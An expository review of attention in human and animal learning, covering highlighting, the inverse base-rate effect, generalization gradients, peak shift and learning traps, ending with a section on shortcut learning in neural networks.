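*Locally Bayesian learning*, which Kruschke proposed in 2006, produces the same shift without prediction errors. It divides the learner into two parts, one with hypotheses about which cues deserve attention and one with hypotheses about which outcomes follow from the attended cues. Each part applies Bayes' rule only to its own hypotheses. On every trial, the learner first finds the pattern of attention that makes the actual outcome most consistent with its current beliefs. Both parts then learn as if that pattern had been correct.

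Suppose the second part is 80% sure that fever means flu. A patient with a fever then has a 10% chance of measles if that belief is true and a 50% chance if it is false. If the learner attends to the fever, the probability of measles is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If it attends only to the rash, about which it knows nothing yet, the probability is 0.5. The learner therefore attends to the rash, links it to measles and leaves its belief about fever unchanged. The order of the cases matters, because a learner that saw measles first would preserve its belief about measles instead.

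This division also reduces how much the learner has to track. If each part has 100 hypotheses, a fully Bayesian learner has to track all 10,000 combinations, while a locally Bayesian one tracks 200 hypotheses. The model can produce both backward blocking and highlighting, which EXIT cannot easily do. But it does not obviously explain why incidental learners would show backward blocking without forward blocking.

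Both models predict that the shift in attention will outlast the original task. Kruschke tested this by giving people new outcomes that depended only on the formerly shared cues. People found it harder to ignore the late distinctive cues than the early ones, as the models predict.

Highlighting might also come from reasoning. A student who sees a cough with a rash might think, "This isn't the flu I know, so it must be the other disease." This *eliminative inference* depends on knowing one outcome better than the other. But Kruschke's participants were right about 92% of the early pairs and 94% of the late ones, and still showed highlighting. In another experiment, the effect persisted when people had only 300 milliseconds to respond, which leaves little time to reason this way. It was somewhat weaker, though, so reasoning may contribute.

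Someone who tries one rule at a time, as in RULEX, could also show highlighting. They might learn "fever means flu", then add "unless there is a rash", and learn nothing about coughs. They would answer "measles" for a cough with a rash. But they would have to guess for a cough alone, and Kruschke's participants chose the early outcome for that cue 86% of the time. Most of them had evidently learned more than one rule and an exception.

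Yoshida and Burling (2012), in *Highlighting*, suggest that the same process helps children learn words. A child who knows "red square" and then hears "red circle" can attend to "circle" and the new shape without revising what "red" means. They argue that this protects earlier learning from new and possibly spurious associations. As with blocking, the benefit depends on having learned the right thing first, because highlighting also protects an early association that is spurious. If the late outcome arrives with several new features, the attention shift alone doesn't show the learner which of them is valid.

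### The inverse base-rate effect

Douglas Medin and Stephen Edelson found a similar pattern in 1988 without training one outcome before the other. In their experiment, one disease appeared three times as often as another. The two diseases shared a symptom, and each also had one of its own. When people saw the two distinctive symptoms together, they tended to choose the rare disease, although the common one was more likely. This is called the *inverse base-rate effect*. Kruschke treats it as a form of highlighting, because people learn about the common disease sooner.

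*Learned predictiveness models predict opposite attention biases in the inverse base-rate effect* (Don, Beesley and Livesey, 2019) uses the effect to compare EXIT with a modified version of Mackintosh's theory. Both models can produce the effect, and Mackintosh's fit people's choices in an earlier experiment better. But they predict opposite attention biases during training. In 93% of 1,000 simulations with random settings, EXIT assigned more attention to the rare outcome's distinctive cue than to the common one's, while Mackintosh's model assigned more to the common outcome's cue in 99% of its simulations.

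Don and colleagues then tracked the gaze of 64 students who were learning which meals caused which allergic reaction. In the group with a common and a rare reaction, students looked about equally at both foods in the common meals, but in the rare meals they looked longer at the distinctive food than at the shared one. This fits EXIT and contradicts the Mackintosh model. It also fits EXIT that, after the right answer appeared, the preference for the distinctive food was strongest early in training and then declined, as it should if people need smaller shifts of attention once they have learned where to look.

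The test results fit EXIT less well. When these students saw the two distinctive foods together, they chose the rare reaction 72% of the time. EXIT implies that they should also have attended more to the rare food, but they looked at both foods equally, even when they chose the rare reaction. The gaze data from those trials were about seven times more probable if there was no difference than if there was one. An earlier study of highlighting found that people looked longer at the late cue in such pairs, so the evidence conflicts. Locally Bayesian learning, which also stores its attention shifts, has the same problem.

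In a brain-imaging study that Don and colleagues describe, when people chose the rare outcome, their brain activity reflected the cue for the common outcome more strongly than the cue for the rare one. They may have chosen by elimination, thinking about the common outcome in order to rule it out.

Tests with single cues raise another difficulty. In several studies, people were more accurate about the common outcome's distinctive cue alone than about the rare one's, yet they favored the rare outcome when the two cues appeared together. EXIT can partly explain this, because cues compete for attention only when they appear together. The model can also treat the experimental setting as a cue. Because the setting has usually appeared with the common outcome, it raises accuracy on the common cue and lowers it on the rare one. EXIT can then match the single-cue results, but only with a very heavy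 weight on the setting, and with that weight it predicts a weaker inverse base-rate effect than people show.

The evidence on the setting is mixed as well. Don and colleagues gave a second group the same 3 to 1 ratio within each set of foods, but arranged the sets so that both reactions were equally frequent overall and the setting predicted neither over the other. Choices of the rare reaction fell from 72% to 56%, which was not reliably different from an even split. If the setting acts as a cue, changing it between training and test should also matter, but an experiment that did this found no change in either the inverse base-rate effect or the advantage of the common cue alone.

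Chen, Don and Livesey (2023), in *Attention biases in the inverse base-rate effect*, propose that attention may not depend on prediction error at all. In their model, the attention a cue attracts is

novelty × (1 + D × strongest association)

where novelty falls as the learner comes to expect the cue, and D sets how much its associations matter. The rare cue attracts attention because people see it less often. According to Chen and colleagues, this simpler model accounts surprisingly well for many of the results that seemed to require shifts driven by error. Kruschke's canonical design would be a harder test of it, because by the end of training the late cue has appeared as often as the early one. Novelty could still matter there, since the late cue is new when people first have to explain the late outcome, and the early cue is already familiar.

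## What generalization gradients show

Blocking and highlighting experiments mostly test people with the cues they saw in training. Outside the laboratory, people often meet objects that differ slightly from the ones they learned about, such as an orange ball instead of a red one. A *generalization gradient* is a curve showing how a learned response weakens as stimuli become less like the trained one. Its slope helps show whether a dimension such as colour controls the response.

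Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish measured gradients in pigeons in 1956. They gave the birds food for pecking a key lit in one colour, at unpredictable intervals so that the birds would keep pecking long after the food stopped. Then they withheld food, lit the key in various colours in random order and counted the pecks. The birds pecked most at the trained colour and less at colours further from it in either direction, so colour must have had some control over their pecking.

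A learner with a flat gradient responds equally to every value on the dimension. The learner may be ignoring the dimension, or may have learned nothing. *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* models the response to a stimulus at distance *d* from the trained one as v · e^(−λd), where *v* is the strength of the learning and λ is how quickly similarity falls with distance. If *v* is 0, the curve is flat for any λ. The learner must therefore still respond strongly to the trained stimulus for a flat gradient to be evidence that the learner is ignoring the dimension.

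The test itself can also change the gradient. As the textbook chapter *Attention & Categorization* points out, an animal may learn during the test that the new stimuli bring no food. Experimenters can avoid this by showing each new stimulus to a separate group, which usually produces flatter gradients.

### Shepard's law

In 1987, Roger Shepard proposed that gradients have the same form in every species and on every dimension. The response falls exponentially with psychological distance, so each further step cuts it by the same proportion.

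Equal steps in wavelength do not look like equal steps in colour, so psychological distance differs from physical distance. Wu and colleagues describe how Shepard worked out psychological distances from how often learners confuse each pair of stimuli. One set of positions has to fit every pair. Ten colours on a single dimension form 45 pairs, with only ten positions to adjust, so a good fit is not guaranteed. Without this constraint, the method could be circular, because stretching the scale could turn almost any falling curve into an exponential one.

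Shepard derived the law from a learner's uncertainty. Suppose an animal eats a berry and finds it nourishing. Other berries of the same kind should be nourishing too, but the animal doesn't know how much that kind varies. Shepard called the range of stimuli that share the consequence the *consequential region*. If berries differ only in size, the region is an interval of unknown length *s*, and the first berry could lie anywhere in it. A second berry at distance *d* then falls inside the region with probability 1 − d/s, or 0 if *d* is greater than *s*. At a distance of 1, the probability is 0.75 for an interval of length 4 and 0.5 for one of length 2. To predict whether the second berry is nourishing, the animal averages over all possible lengths:

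g(d) = ∫ p(s) · (1 − d/s) ds, for *s* from *d* to infinity

The result depends on p(s), the probability of each length. If the animal knows only the average length, 1/k, the distribution that assumes least is exponential, k · e^(−ks). Finding one nourishing berry then raises the probability of long intervals in proportion to their length, because a random berry is more likely to land in a long one. *Universal law of generalization (1)* (2024) sets out this step, which gives p(s) = k² · s · e^(−ks). The integral is then exactly e^(−kd). With *k* equal to 1, the response is 0.37 of its maximum at a distance of 1, 0.14 at 2 and 0.05 at 3. Shepard and Kannappan say in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* that any reasonable choice of initial probabilities gives roughly the same curve.

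Shepard's law has held up in different settings. In *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, for example, bees' generalization followed the law for both the distance and the direction of a landmark. The law fits less well when the stimuli are very similar or the test comes after a delay. Learners then confuse the trained stimulus with similar ones, so the gradient looks more like a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a rounded top instead of a sharp point.

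Shepard's derivation also covers only one trained stimulus and one new stimulus. Tenenbaum and Griffiths extended it to several examples in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, where the size principle makes the gradient narrower with more examples. Shepard expected gradients to take many forms when some stimuli go unrewarded.

An exponential gradient doesn't show that an animal is reasoning about regions, although the derivation seems to favour the view that learners weigh hypotheses. A network that learns from its errors can produce the same curve. Shepard and Kannappan built one with 20 input units, one for each stimulus on a dimension, and further units that responded to wider and wider ranges. They set the connections to these units to weaken exponentially as the ranges widened. After they trained the network on stimulus 10, its response fell exponentially on both sides.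 *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* reports an approximately exponential gradient in another network, which represents stimuli by their features and pairs of features.

### When a gradient is flat

Jenkins and Harrison showed in 1960 that a cue can accompany every reward and still gain little control over behavior. They rewarded pigeons for pecking a key while a 1,000-hertz tone played. For some birds the tone was always on, and these birds later pecked about equally at every pitch. Other birds also had periods of silence, when pecking earned nothing, and their gradients peaked at 1,000 hertz. In a 1962 follow-up, pigeons learned to peck at 1,000 hertz but not at 950, and their gradients were even steeper.

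On the attention account, the birds had to learn that sound mattered. They had no reason to attend to a tone that never changed, but they had one when they needed to tell the tone apart from silence or from another pitch.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule can explain the effect of silence without any change in attention. Suppose the lit key stands out four times as much as the tone. If both are always present, they compete for a total strength of 1, and the key ends with 0.8 and the tone with 0.2. A very different tone lowers the prediction of food only from 1 to 0.8, so the gradient is almost flat. But if the key is also lit during silence, when no food comes, its strength falls to 0 and the tone's rises to 1. A very different tone then lowers the prediction from 1 to 0, so the gradient is steep.

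Karl Lashley and Marjorie Wade argued in 1946 that animals show a gradient only after comparing different values on a dimension. The flat gradients fit both this claim and the attention account. Guttman and Kalish's pigeons seem to contradict the claim, because they showed peaked gradients after training with a single colour. But those birds had seen other colours before the experiment and could compare colours during the test.

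Later work by David Thomas and his colleagues gives some support to the attention explanation. They found that pigeons trained to tell two colours apart later had steeper gradients for the tilt of a line. Neither competition between colour and tilt nor attention to colour alone can easily explain this. The birds may have become more attentive in general or learned to ignore the background.

Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, found a similar flat gradient in people who had two equally good cues. Students learned which of two artists had made pictures of nine coloured circles. One artist's circles might be bluer and larger, and the other's greener and smaller. The instructions told each student to attend to either colour or size. In the test, 184 students classified pictures with more extreme colours or sizes. Their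 accuracy did not reliably change along the dimension they had not been told to attend to, and students who could use only that dimension were close to guessing.

Prediction error alone cannot explain this result, because colour and size predicted the artist equally well. Attention can explain it, but so can a prior from the instructions, which said that one dimension might be the most helpful.

### Peak shift

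Training an animal to respond to one stimulus but not to a similar one can shift its strongest response away from the rewarded stimulus, in the direction opposite the unrewarded one. This is called *peak shift*. Harley Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a light of 550 nanometres but not at one with a slightly longer wavelength. When tested, they pecked most at a light of about 540 nanometres, which had never brought food.

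Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in 1937. In his account, reward creates a gradient of excitation around the rewarded stimulus, and lack of reward creates a gradient of inhibition around the unrewarded one. The strength of the response is excitation minus inhibition. In the example below, both gradients are Gaussian with a standard deviation of two steps, and inhibition is 0.6 times as strong as excitation.

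| Stimulus | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrewarded stimulus | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Halfway between the two | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Rewarded stimulus | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| One step beyond it | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Two steps beyond | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Four steps beyond | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

One step beyond the rewarded stimulus, excitation falls by 0.12 but inhibition falls by 0.17, so the response rises. It rises only because the excitation curve has a rounded top. If both curves were exponential and equally steep, excitation and inhibition would fall by the same proportion beyond the rewarded stimulus, and the peak would stay at that stimulus. Peak shift therefore fits the other evidence that gradients are rounded when stimuli are very similar.

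A learner that weighs hypotheses could also show peak shift if its perception is noisy. It knows that the consequential region ends somewhere between the two trained stimuli. A stimulus that seems near that boundary might be the unrewarded one, so a stimulus slightly further away is a safer choice. In *A jump to the left and a step to the right*, Gallaghar, Provost and Bizo tested Spence's account against another account, in which learners judge each stimulus against the average of those they have seen. On that account, the peak moves if the test stimuli have a different average from the training stimuli.

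### People who use a rule and people who use similarity

People show peak shift less reliably than pigeons. After learning to tell two similar stimuli apart, people often respond most strongly at the far end of the dimension, as if they had learned the rule "the greener, the more likely".

*Peak Shift and Rules in Human Generalization* (Lee, Hayes and Lovibond, 2018) tested whether peak shift in people could come from averaging different strategies. The stimuli were eleven circles ranging from green to blue. In the first experiment, the sixth circle was followed by a snack from an imaginary vending machine 75% of the time, and the fourth never was. People then rated, without feedback, how likely each circle was to bring a snack, and answered questions about the rule they had used. The second experiment used electric shocks instead of snacks and a slightly wider range of colours.

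| | Snack experiment | Shock experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People who learned about both circles | 46 | 33 |
| Stated a directional rule, such as "greener" | 34 | 14 |
| Stated a similarity rule | 11 | 18 |
| Highest average rating | seventh circle, but weak evidence of a peak | seventh circle, with a reliable rise and fall |

Ratings matched people's rules, staying high to the end of the range for those with a directional rule and peaking around the trained circle for those with a similarity rule. Averaging the two groups' ratings can create a peak that neither group has. For example, if the directional group rates the sixth, seventh and eleventh circles at 0.7, 0.9 and 1, and the similarity group rates them at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the averages are 0.8, 0.85 and 0.55, with the peak at the seventh circle.

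Only one person in each similarity group showed a clear peak shift. In both groups, the data were three to four times more probable if people rated the sixth and seventh circles equally than if they rated them differently. Gradients vary much less from pigeon to pigeon than from person to person, so averaging is a poor explanation of peak shift in pigeons.

Another 73 people in the snack experiment saw only the sixth circle. A single colour gives no evidence for a directional rule, yet 43 of them stated one, and 35 of those 43 chose "greener". Many people apparently associated green with "go". They could not have learned this from errors during training, so the result is good evidence that they already had preferences before it began.

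The same person can also use both strategies. Lee and Livesey told 89 of their students to watch a dimension that was useful on only half the test trials. On those trials, accuracy rose and then fell towards the extremes if the students had been unable to use their rule on the previous trial. If they had been able to use it, accuracy tended to keep rising. Lee and Livesey did this analysis after seeing the overall results, so the finding needs replicating. The other 95 students could use their rule on every trial. They were most accurate on the extreme pictures, even though they rated these as the least typical of the artist. Using a rule would produce that combination, but relying on broad similarity would not.

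Livesey and McLaren (2009) saw people change strategy during a test. At first the gradient showed a peak shift, but later it rose all the way to the end of the colour range. The early peak shift was linked to people being unable to describe the difference between the two trained colours. This suggests that people generalize by similarity until they find a rule. The early stage fits either Shepard's kind of inference or learning from errors, and the later stage fits a preference for simple rules.

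### Why one gradient is rarely enough

Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch (2026), in *Is Generalization General?*, found that the wording of the question also affects the gradient, so its shape is not always a reliable sign of whether people used similarity (peaked) or a rule (rising). They taught 277 people about two shades of grey, each with its own outcome or category. After the same training, some people judged how well a new shade fitted one of these outcomes or categories, while others compared the two. About 20% more of the gradients were peaked when people judged only one. Asking for yes-or-no decisions instead of ratings made the gradients steeper. Some of the apparent rule use may therefore begin only when people are asked to compare.

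In the Generalized Context Model, the steepness of a similarity gradient depends on the dimension's attention weight multiplied by the learner's overall discrimination, so a steep gradient doesn't necessarily mean strong attention. A learner with a weight of 0.9 and a discrimination of 1 has the same gradient as one with a weight of 0.3 and a discrimination of 3. Measuring a second dimension in the same learner helps separate attention from discrimination, because overall discrimination affects both gradients equally and their relative steepness depends on attention.

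*When time matters* notes that if there is an unrewarded stimulus on each side of the rewarded one, neither Spence's account nor the averaging of rules predicts peak shift. The two inhibitory gradients in Spence's account cancel out, and there is no directional rule that fits the training stimuli. A symmetrical gradient in such an experiment therefore supports neither account over the other.

For someone trained on red balls, a steep gradient for colour and a flat one for shape would show that they relied on colour, and steep gradients for both would suggest that they had learned "red and round". The gradients would not show whether the person came to rely on those features through errors, inference or an earlier preference. To find that out, researchers have to change what learners experience before the test and keep the test the same, as Jenkins and Harrison did with periods of silence.

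## When human biases help and when they mislead

People who attend to only one or two features of an object can learn about those features quickly but may not notice when another feature matters. Psychologists therefore disagree about whether selective attention protects people from spurious cues or only makes them commit early to one cue. The answer depends largely on whether people find out about the things they avoid as well as the things they choose.

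### Why attention might evolve

Kruschke and Hullinger (2010), in *Evolution of attention in learning*, argue that selective attention makes learning faster, so it would be useful even to a learner with unlimited capacity. They tested this with simulated evolution. A common view is instead that attention is selective because the brain can process only so much at once.

Each simulated creature was a small neural network that sat on the sea floor and had to decide whether to eat what floated past. Which features mattered depended on the context. For example, colour might show what was edible at high tide, and shape at low tide. The tide alone would not show what was edible, but it would determine which feature to use. The researchers reassigned the features' roles at random in each generation, so creatures could not inherit knowledge of those roles.

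Every cue had its own internal copy in the network, and connections from other cues could strengthen or weaken that copy. "High tide" could therefore come to strengthen colour and suppress shape. Kruschke and Hullinger call this attention. The first generation had no such connections. Each creature met 80 items in its lifetime and found out after each decision whether the item was edible. Its fitness rose with each right decision and fell with each wrong one, so quick learners did better than slow ones that ended up equally accurate. Fitter creatures were more likely to have offspring, which differed from them by small random changes.

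Kruschke and Hullinger ran 50 populations of 100 creatures for 4,000 generations, and 43 of the populations evolved attention. Four others learned to classify every item without it, but they were less fit because they learned more slowly. The remaining three got stuck with networks that could classify at most seven of the eight kinds of item.

The creatures with attention also showed highlighting when the researchers reset them and trained them on one outcome before another. Highlighting had played no part in their fitness, so it may be a side effect of a mechanism that evolved for fast learning, even though it looks like a mistake when the evidence for both outcomes is equal. Kruschke and Hullinger used highlighting as their sign of attention, so this argument would be circular without other evidence. But the networks that showed highlighting also had fast-learning connections between cues,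 and these connections hardly changed in the four populations without highlighting.

Attention helped more in some environments than in others. For the last three rows of the table, the researchers searched directly for the best learning rates instead of simulating evolution.

| Environment | Benefit of attention |
|---|---|
| The context changes every few items and keeps coming back | Large |
| The context changes after every item | Similar on average, but fitness varies more between generations |
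| The context changes once in a lifetime | Small |
| The context matters, but a network without attention can learn every item | Faster learning: the typical error over a lifetime falls from 0.21 to 0.17 |
| All cues are equally useful and the items come in random order | Little or none |
| The same items, but one cue stays constant for several items at a time | Clear |

Attention helps most when the learner will need its old knowledge again. A creature that ignores colour at low tide keeps what it knows about colour for the next high tide. If high tide never returns, the creature can overwrite that knowledge.

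These results support the claim that attention protects learners from misleading cues, but only from cues that have already failed in some context. They don't show that attention helps with red balls, where colour and shape always agree. The creatures also found out whether an item was edible even when they left it alone, an advantage people often lack.

### How a learning trap forms

Someone who hears a dull talk at a good weekly lecture series may stop going and never learn that the talk was unusual. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect, and their version depends on bad luck. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) shows that selective attention can produce a similar effect even when outcomes are completely predictable.

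In one experiment, 101 people were asked to collect honey from cartoon bees. The bees had two or six legs, stripes or spots, single or double wings, and antennae or none. A bee was dangerous if it had a particular combination of two features, such as two legs and spots, so four of the 16 kinds were dangerous. Approaching a friendly bee earned $0.02, approaching a dangerous one cost $0.10, and avoiding a bee earned nothing. After avoiding a bee, only one of the two groups found out what would have happened if they had approached it.

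Suppose a two-legged spotted bee stings someone, who concludes that two-legged bees are dangerous. They then avoid all two-legged bees, including the striped ones, which are harmless. Every bee they approach from then on is friendly, so the rule seems to work. They have fallen into a *learning trap*, a false belief that lasts because it leads the learner to avoid the experiences that would correct it.

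After 64 trials, both groups took a test without feedback. People who had seen outcomes only for the bees they approached chose correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the other group. More guessing alone doesn't explain the lower score, because the first group's choices matched a one-feature rule 83% of the time, compared with 74% for the other group.

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, found the trap again in a longer series of experiments. About 45% of people settled on a one-feature rule and only about 20% learned the correct one, according to Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024), in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*. Trapped people were usually convinced they had mastered the task. Budiono and colleagues also ran their own version, in which people gained 1 point for a friendly bee and lost 5 for a sting. About half of people fell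 into the trap, and more practice alone did not reliably get them out of it.

Rich and Gureckis (2015) used simulations to show when attention is responsible. They switched attention learning on and off in ALCOVE, the model that learns attention from errors, and varied the feedback.

| When the model saw outcomes | Attention learning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After every bee | On | Soon reached the best possible score |
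| After every bee | Off | Avoided too many friendly bees |
| Only after approaching | On | Kept avoiding some friendly bees |
| Only after approaching | Off | Came close to the best score, but learned more slowly to avoid dangerous bees |
| Equally often as in the third row, but on random trials | On | No lasting bias |

Attention therefore helped the model when it saw every outcome and harmed it when its own choices determined what it saw. The trapped model lacked outcomes for exactly the bees that would have corrected it, and the last row rules out a general shortage of feedback as the cause of the harm.

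### Does attention cause the trap in people?

In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) tried to cause the trap by changing the order of the first 24 bees. One group saw dangerous bees before they had seen every kind of friendly bee, so a single feature seemed to separate dangerous bees from friendly ones. Another group saw all the friendly kinds first, and a third saw the bees in random order. These bees varied on three dimensions, and people lost 3 points per sting instead of 5. The table shows the rules people used in the final test.

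| Outcomes shown | Early order | Correct rule | One-feature rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For every bee | Random | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| For every bee | One feature seems enough | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| For every bee | All friendly kinds first | 84% | 4% | 13% |
| Only for approached bees | Random | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| Only for approached bees | One feature seems enough | 40% | 43% | 17% |
| Only for approached bees | All friendly kinds first | 54% | 29% | 17% |

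When people saw outcomes only for the bees they approached, the misleading order doubled the share who were trapped. It made little difference when they saw every outcome. So early experience can start a trap, but the trap lasts only if people miss the evidence against it because of what they avoid.

Liu and colleagues fitted a version of ALCOVE to each person's choices to find out whether attention was involved. They measured bias as the difference between the attention weights on the two relevant dimensions, divided by the sum of all three weights. For example, weights of 0.8, 1.6 and 0.1 give a bias of (1.6 − 0.8) / 2.5, or 0.32. The average bias was highest in the group that had the misleading order and saw outcomes only for the bees they approached.

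An earlier analysis suggests that the bias comes before the trap. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Relationship Between Selective Attention and the Formation of Learning Traps*, found that people with a stronger bias early in training were more likely to avoid friendly bees in the final test. The researchers warn against reading too much into this, because attention to legs could lead people to believe that legs matter, but the belief could just as easily direct their attention. They also measured attention from people's choices, not from where they looked, so someone who avoids two-legged bees for any reason will seem to be attending to legs. The 75 people in this analysis were also the random-order group in the 2025 study, so the two samples are not fully independent.

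Other accounts can explain the trap too. In RULEX, a person would keep the rule "avoid two-legged bees" because it produces no errors they can see. Someone who weighs hypotheses but strongly favours short rules could get stuck in the same way, even while seeing the stripes and spots clearly. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a narrow rule combined with avoidance keeps people trapped, but weaker evidence that people adopt the rule because their attention is narrow.

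### Why young children escape more often

If narrow attention leads people into traps, young children should fall into them less often, because they spread their attention more widely. In a study described in Ohio State University's *Young kids avoid one learning trap that often snares adults*, Nathaniel Blanco, Brandon Turner and Vladimir Sloutsky tracked the gaze of 30 children aged four and five and 38 adults. During the task, the features that mattered changed without warning. The children looked at more of the features from the start and were more likely than the adults to notice the change.

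Children also take more risks to find things out. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Liquin and Gopnik (2021) adapted the bee task to blocks with black or white spots or stripes. Some blocks, called "zaffs", switched on a machine and earned a reward, while the others brought a penalty. People had to use two features to identify zaffs, and could get stuck on a wrong rule if they used only one. Children aged four to seven tried more blocks than adults did and learned the true rule better.

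Liquin and Gopnik considered whether children expect fewer bad outcomes than adults or are more willing to risk them. The evidence favours the second possibility. Both children and adults expected an untested block to cause a loss if it resembled one that had already done so, but the children more often tried it anyway.

In their last study, Liquin and Gopnik gave each age group the kind of evidence that the other group usually produced. Children who saw what adults typically see drew the same conclusions as adults, and adults who saw what children typically see learned like children. This is the strongest evidence that the age groups differ in these tasks because of missing experience rather than a different way of interpreting it. The study doesn't show whether attention influences which blocks people try.

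It is also unclear why children spread their attention. They may be unable to filter out distractions, or they may like to gather information widely. *Exploration, Distributed Attention, and Development of Category Learning* reports research with 201 adults and children designed to distinguish between these explanations. Based on their modelling, Turner, Sloutsky and colleagues (2023) attribute children's resistance to traps partly to poorer working memory and partly to greater interest in the dimensions themselves. Wide exploration also has a drawback. Even after the children in Liquin and Gopnik's study had learned the rule, they collected rewards less efficiently than adults.

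### Attempts to prevent traps

Rich and Gureckis first tried to widen people's attention. In one remedy, they gave each bee distinctive features so that people would treat it as an individual. In another, they hid some features at random so that people could not rely on just one. Both remedies improved performance in long simulations with ALCOVE, where distinctive features came close to matching full feedback, but neither worked with people. Lee, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* that adding randomness to the outcomes also failed.

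Changing the order in which people met the bees was little more effective. Liu and colleagues expected people to learn the correct rule more often if they met all the friendly kinds first, but this did not reliably happen in the main experiment or in two follow-ups. The share of trapped people fell in only one of the three experiments.

Watching someone else helps some trapped people. In an experiment by Budiono and colleagues, trapped people saw which bees a partner (actually a computer program) approached, but not what happened to the partner. About a third of the 25 people whose partner used the correct rule went on to learn it, while none of the 19 who continued alone did. More than 90% of people whose partner was trapped by the other one-feature rule stayed trapped, even though that partner also approached bees they wrongly avoided. In five later experiments, reported in *Decision rule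 inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025), most trapped people stayed trapped even after watching a partner who used the correct rule. One difficulty is that learners have to work out the partner's rule from a series of choices.

Reversing the payoffs works much better. In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) made the rare combination bring a large gain and everything else a small loss, and far fewer people fell into the trap. Someone who believes that all two-legged bees are valuable will approach the striped ones too, lose a point each time and soon discover the mistake.

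Lee and colleagues also describe a remedy that does not change the payoffs. When people regularly saw how their earnings compared with the best possible earnings, fewer fell into the trap and more learned the correct rule. As with full feedback, people could see that they were missing something. Most successful remedies have changed what people find out, and targeting attention alone has done little. But feedback is not always enough. In the experiments of Malhotra and colleagues, the people who ignored colour patches did so even though they saw the right answer after every training picture.

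### Is the trap a reasonable price for fast learning?

One defense of selective attention is that a trapped person has found a simple rule that avoids every sting, which is better than a long and unsuccessful search. In a typical block of 16 bees, the correct rule earns 12 points and a one-feature rule earns 8. In the 2025 experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who mostly used a one-feature rule without full feedback finished with an average of 98 points, including the 50 they started with. Those who mostly used the correct rule averaged 123, and those with no clear rule averaged 85.

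People can also keep using a simple rule after the environment changes. Lee and colleagues changed which combination was dangerous partway through the task, for example from two legs with single wings to two legs with double wings. Of the 21 people who were avoiding all two-legged bees, 19 kept doing so to the end and none noticed the change. Warning a new group that the rule might change made almost no difference to people who used this strategy. But avoiding all two-legged bees still earned 8 points a block after the change, whereas people who had learned the correct rule lost points until they adjusted.

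Whether exploring is worth the risk depends on how often the learner will meet the same kind of bee again. Suppose a friendly bee is worth 1 point and a sting costs *L* points. The learner thinks that an untested kind is dangerous with probability *p*, expects to meet it *n* times including now, and knows that one try will settle the matter. Trying it brings an expected gain of (1 − p) · n and an expected loss of p · L, so it is worth trying if

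p < n / (n + L)

| Meetings expected | Worth trying if a sting costs 3 and *p* is below | Worth trying if a sting costs 5 and *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 28 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

In the 2015 experiment, people met each combination of the two relevant features 16 times, and a sting lost them five times as much as a friendly bee earned. At the start, they should have tried an untested combination unless they were more than 76% sure that it was dangerous. Being stung by two-legged spotted bees gives little reason to be that sure about two-legged striped ones. Exploration was probably worthwhile in these experiments, at least early on, although people could not have known exactly how many tries they would need.

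The reply is much stronger when a mistake could be disastrous. If a sting meant losing 1,000 points, even someone who expected 28 meetings should avoid the bee unless the chance of danger was below about 3%. Such caution is sensible with unfamiliar mushrooms but a poor way to choose a restaurant, where one bad meal does little harm and a good one could lead to years of visits.

The calculation also includes only the learner's own gains and losses. Rich and Gureckis give the example of a firm that rejects every applicant with a certain attribute after a few bad hires, so it never sees how well other people with that attribute would have done the job. The firm may still fill its posts with good employees and have little reason to change its rule, while much of the harm falls on the applicants it wrongly rejects.

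## How neural networks choose among equally predictive cues

A network that learns from a fixed set of labelled pictures cannot fall into a learning trap, because its answers do not affect which pictures it sees next. It can still show *shortcut learning*, which means relying on a spurious cue that works on its training data but fails when conditions change.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot's control network on two sets of demonstrations. One set combined camera position A with instruction C, and the other combined position B with instruction D. When they then gave instruction D with the camera in position A, the robot carried out instruction C. The instruction and the camera position had predicted the right movements equally well in training, and the network had come to rely on the camera position. Networks trained on large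 collections of robot data are prone to this kind of shortcut because these collections combine many smaller sets, each with its own setting and tasks.

Which cue a network ends up using depends on how well the cue predicts the answer, how easily the network can extract it, when during training the cue becomes reliable, and chance.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call a cue's reliability its *predictivity* and the ease of extracting it its *availability*. They generated artificial data with two cues and varied both properties. The core cue gave the right answer 90% of the time. The other cue was never more reliable than that, but they made it more available by amplifying its signal. They measured how much more a trained network relied on the more available cue than the statistically best classifier would.

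When the two cues were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When that cue's signal was 64 times as large as the other's, they relied on it too much even if it was right only 85% of the time. This bias grew as the researchers added layers. Linear networks showed little of it, but one nonlinear layer was enough to produce it. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where each shape's colour was a clue to the category, a standard image network relied too heavily on whichever shape covered more of the picture. That may be why networks often use the background instead of the object.

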